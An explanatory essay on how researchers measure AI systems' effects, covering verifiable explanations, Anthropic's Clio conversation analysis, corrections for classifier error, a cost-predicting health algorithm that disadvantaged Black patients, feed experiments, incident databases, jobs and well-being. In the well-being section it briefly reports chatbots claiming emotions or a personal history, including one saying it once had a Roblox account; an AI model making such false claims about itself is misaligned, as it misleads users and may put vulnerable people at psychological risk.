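An explanation is most likely to reveal an error if it makes the answer quick to verify. "Income too low" gives a loan officer little to check, whereas "Income of £24,000, from a payslip dated March 2023" lets the officer see within seconds that the figure is old. An attribution of +7 for debts may be faithful to the model, but it doesn't show whether the debts were recorded correctly.

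*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. A source helps only if someone opens it and can judge it. For example, a bank statement is more useful to a loan officer than to a customer who doesn't know what the lender is looking for.

Knowing a task well can help people notice when a system is wrong, even without an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper cites an experiment in which an AI system was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest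 that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the system.

The apartment experiments suggest two inexpensive changes for the lender. Loan officers could record their own decision before seeing the system's, and the software could flag unusual applications. Both changes would take time, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that such designs need further testing.

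### Do these results apply to developers and auditors?

In many of these experiments, lay people had a few minutes to judge a series of artificial cases. Developers and auditors usually have more time, can run further tests, and look for faults in the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves read their model's weights, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and chose apartments that would expose the problem. Likewise, the doctors found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model by examining its curves, rather than while deciding how to treat one patient.

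Practitioners also want different things from explanations. Those interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues wanted monitoring tools they could adapt to their own field, with clear findings they could act on. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence that people who can accurately predict a system's behaviour are better at debugging it.

However, expertise does not guarantee that people will notice problems. Most of the data scientists in the 2020 study missed most of the planted problems in the data, even though the task was close to their ordinary work. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

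The same study suggests why explanations may still be more useful to auditors than to loan officers. Each of the six problems was noticed by at least one of the 11 participants, so a team that pooled its findings could have caught them all. An auditor who finds a fault in a model can have it corrected for every future applicant, but a loan officer has to notice each wrong refusal separately, often with nobody else checking the case.

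## What can these tools show about effects on society?

An AI system's effects on society depend on who uses it, what they use it for and what would have happened without it. Suppose a lender uses the same neural network to assess business loan applications in two towns. In the first town, a rejected applicant can try four other lenders. In the second, there are no other lenders, so a rejection may mean that a shop never opens. The network's weights, decision and explanation could be identical in both towns, even though the effects differ.

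### How companies study conversations without reading them

A chatbot company stores millions of conversations that could show what people use its product for, but its staff can't read them all and most users wouldn't want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's solution, which is to have language models do the reading. It works like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
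2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and gathers them into groups.
3. Another model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system deletes any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
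5. The system sorts the groups into broader categories, and analysts see only the descriptions and totals.

If a baker asks for help after a bank refuses a £30,000 loan, the first step might reduce the conversation to "appeal a refused loan application". If hundreds of other people asked for similar help, the analysts would see a group with that title and its share of all conversations, but they would see nothing if only six people did.

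Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to test Clio, which assigned 94 per cent of them to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio's groups of similar conversations also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which nobody could have recognised from a single conversation.

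That accuracy figure applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests didn't cover questions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one. For example, when asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer from a request for a book recommendation that the user prefers to sit still. It will also find a problem in every conversation if asked to, however small the problem is. The instructions for writing titles also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group's title can make it sound worse than most of the conversations in it.

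A second run on the same data produces different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to estimate how common something is with a classifier that has fixed categories, rather than from the sizes of these groups.

Clio has no formal guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. Before Anthropic released some results in August 2026, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of the system with artificial medical conversations and showed in *CLIOPATRA* that several layers of protection can fail together. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size. This should make leaks less likely but will also hide more rare uses, which may include some of the most harmful.

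### What people use chatbots for

Anthropic publishes much of what it learns this way in its Economic Index. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal uses made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. The most common results were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. This increase is a useful check on the classifier because the deadline is known independently.

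The product people use affects how much they delegate to Claude. Someone writing a blog post in Anthropic's chat products typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, which is designed for programming and works more independently, a typical session that produces a blog post contains one human request.

OpenAI's largest published study of ChatGPT covers use up to mid-2025. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI (2026) reported that the balance between work and other uses continued to follow past trends in the first quarter of 2026. The fastest-growing tasks at work included creating content, writing health records and finding information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that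 people use ChatGPT more often over time, and for a wider range of tasks.

These figures cover only individual accounts, so a falling share of work messages could mean that workers have moved to company accounts. If 100 people each send ten work messages and ten personal ones, the work share is 50 per cent. If half of them switch to a company account for work, the share on individual accounts falls to 33 per cent, even though everyone uses ChatGPT for work as much as before. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* points out that the 2025 study also left out people under 18, people who weren't logged in and those who had refused to let OpenAI train on their data.

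Comparing companies is harder still. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each use a different language model to sort conversations and report the results at different levels of detail. Companies also choose which subjects to report. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two of them don't mention erotic or pornographic content.

### Correcting for classifier errors

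A classifier's errors can distort a total even when the sample is enormous. Consider a company whose classifier labels 5 per cent of conversations as requests for medical advice. In a sample that people have checked by hand, it catches 80 per cent of the real requests and wrongly labels 2 per cent of the other conversations. If *p* is the true share of medical requests, then

0.80*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.05.

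Solving this for *p* gives a general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The true share of requests here is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8 per cent. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 3,846 are real requests. The classifier correctly flags 3,077 of them and wrongly flags 1,923 other conversations, for a total of 5,000.

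The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the false positive rate were really 4 per cent, the true share would be 1.3 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent, the true share would be 5.1 per cent. Checking more conversations by hand would settle which is right, but collecting another million wouldn't. Error rates can also change over time. If a new version of the chatbot wrote in a style that raised the false positive rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the observed share would rise from 5 to about 6 per cent without any change in what people asked for.

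Classification errors matter most when the event being measured is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations were classified as concerning politics or social issues, 0.01 per cent as asking whom or what to vote for, and 0.002 per cent as breaking the company's rules on elections. If the classifier caught 90 per cent of conversations about politics or social issues and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, their true share would be 5.3 per cent, close to the reported figure. But a false positive rate of 0.002 per cent, or one conversation in 50,000, would be enough to produce all the flags for rule-breaking.

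To be reasonably sure that the false positive rate was below 0.001 per cent, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 harmless conversations without finding any false flags. The classifier's result is still useful as an upper limit. Even if the classifier missed half of all violations, they would make up no more than about 0.004 per cent of conversations.

### Independent checks on company data

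Companies have an interest in making their products look good, and they control most of the evidence. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (Guo) quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford University on the companies' reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Companies sometimes also use a product to assess its own performance. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) used Claude to assess how successful Claude was at users' tasks.

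Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven sets of conversations that researchers collected with users' consent. It contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so they include little of the long, independent work that agents now do. WildChat, a widely used public collection, comes from people who let researchers publish what they typed in return for a free chatbot, and these people may not be typical.

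Researchers can also get data from users, who can demand a copy of their own data under the EU's GDPR and then donate it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 825,000 interactions that 300 people donated in this way. That is an average of 2,750 each, enough to follow how a person's use changes over time, but 300 volunteers can't represent hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which the company let outside teams from Stanford, the University of Oxford and METR design their own studies of its data. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters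 of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

The researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they were not fully independent. Anthropic chose teams it already knew and paid for the analysis. It also checked every result before handing it over, and removed or redacted 1.8 to 3.3 per cent of the groups of conversations. Claude decided which tasks were consequential, and nobody could read the conversations to check its decisions. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

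### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Usage data show what people do with a system, but not whether it treats them well. To find out, researchers have to compare the system's outputs with what happened to the people concerned. The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published in 2019.

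American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. They then counted the chronic illnesses of patients with the same score.

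Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify automatically for the same help. At the qualifying score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that treating equally sick patients equally would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm didn't use race as an input. The cause was that its developers had trained it to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for future need. But Black patients had medical costs about $1,800 a year lower than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would have found little wrong.

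Attributions, which can sometimes reveal proxies for race, might not have helped much either. They could have accurately shown how the model predicted costs, and still nobody might have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had a separate measure of health to compare with the scores. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

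The imaginary lender could make the same mistake. If it trained its network to predict profit instead of repayment, the network might favour borrowers who often pay late fees, and a chart of the most important inputs could still look sensible.

### Feeds and access to platform data

The effects of systems that recommend posts or videos are harder to measure, because people choose whom to follow and what to read. Conservative users may see more conservative posts because the algorithm promotes such posts or because the users follow conservative accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues separated these two causes with a 2023 experiment on nearly 5,000 American users of the social network X. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed, and surveyed them after seven weeks. The researchers didn't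 need X's permission, because users can choose between the feeds themselves.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more, and their views on several political questions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see after it was off. This also helps explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no clear effect on political attitudes. Those experiments switched the algorithm off, which does not necessarily measure the effects it has already had.

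X published much of its recommendation code. Readers could learn from it how the program ranked posts, but not which accounts users would later follow or how users' opinions would change.

Many questions about platforms require data that only the companies have. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers have been able to apply for such data since October 2025. This covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and are studying a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or children. The company can ask the regulator to change an approved request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

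This gives researchers a stronger position than those in Anthropic's pilot, since a regulator makes the decision and the company can't simply withdraw. The Commission can also impose penalties, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which is a separate right under the act. But the act wouldn't help anyone study the imaginary lender, which is not an online platform, and it covers a chatbot only if the service is in a category it regulates.

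### Incident databases

Another way to track harm is to collect cases. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, gathers reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems. Most of the reports come from the press, and anyone can submit one. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before.

That increase doesn't show that AI became 56 per cent more harmful, because more people were using AI and journalists were paying it more attention. If 1,000 people suffer a certain kind of harm in one year and the press reports 2 per cent of the cases, the database gains 20 incidents. If 800 people suffer it the next year and the press reports 5 per cent, the database gains 40, twice as many, even though a fifth fewer people were harmed. Dividing incidents by the number of users would account for growing use, but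 not for changes in reporting.

The cases that reach the press are also unusual. A fake video of a politician is easy to recognise and makes a good story, whereas a person whom an algorithm wrongly ranks low may never find out. The patients in Obermeyer's study had no reason to suspect that the score disadvantaged them, so none of them could have reported it. Databases that depend on English-language news will also miss many incidents outside English-speaking countries.

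Legal duties to report incidents reduce this bias only for the kinds of harm the law defines. Whittlestone and Clark proposed going further, with governments monitoring concrete cases of harm from AI at a national level. Governments could look for cases instead of waiting for complaints, for example by checking a random sample of refused benefit claims each year. Existing databases still help reveal how systems fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and developers can then test new products for it.

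### Jobs

To say that AI caused a change in employment, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They most often do this by comparing changes in two groups. If annual wage growth falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent in occupations that use AI heavily, and from 2.5 to 2 per cent in others, the estimated effect of AI is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 percentage point. This estimate is correct only if growth would have fallen by the same amount in both groups without AI.

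*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) applied this method to 321 occupations, using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude to identify those highly exposed to AI. It estimates that real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated fall was 24.3 per cent for service workers, while the highest earners showed no significant change.

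The pattern gives some reason to doubt the supposed effect. Low-paid American workers' pay grew unusually fast during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and that growth might have slowed anyway. Anthropic's index also began only in 2025, so it can't show which occupations were using AI when the supposed effect began.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Using payroll records, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, with little change in pay. The two results may be compatible, because an average across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers. But the studies also measured exposure differently, and neither could assign AI to some occupations at random.

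Interviews can suggest what to look for. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of agents grew. Both findings fit the payroll study. But Anthropic sells Claude and is not a typical employer, and companies also hire less when interest rates rise or sales fall.

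Asking workers directly has similar limits. In the June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their use of Claude. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegating may have given them good reason for optimism, or optimists may delegate more. Only 12 per cent of the respondents were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees.

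Better evidence would come from employers that introduced AI in a random order, with wages and employment taken from payroll or tax records. Experiments within companies can still miss effects on the wider economy. If a call centre with AI takes customers from one without it, the first may keep all its staff while the second cuts jobs. Comparing the two would make AI look good for employment, even though the total number of jobs had fallen.

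### Well-being

Research on well-being often starts with conversations because they are easier to collect than information about people's lives. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests detectors for chatbot behavior that might put a user at psychological risk, such as claiming to have emotions or a personal history. In one flagged reply, a chatbot said it used to have an account on the gaming platform Roblox. The detectors flagged few replies for most risk factors in a sample of 10,066 from WildChat. A flag doesn't mean that anyone came to harm; the person who read about the Roblox account, for example, may have found it funny.

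Loneliness could lead people to use chatbots more, so finding many lonely people among heavy users wouldn't show that chatbots made them lonely. In a 2025 experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day were lonelier at the end. But the researchers had randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so they couldn't tell whether heavy use had caused the loneliness. To test that, a study could ask a randomly chosen group of regular users to cut down, then compare their sleep, friendships and mood with those of people who carried on as before.
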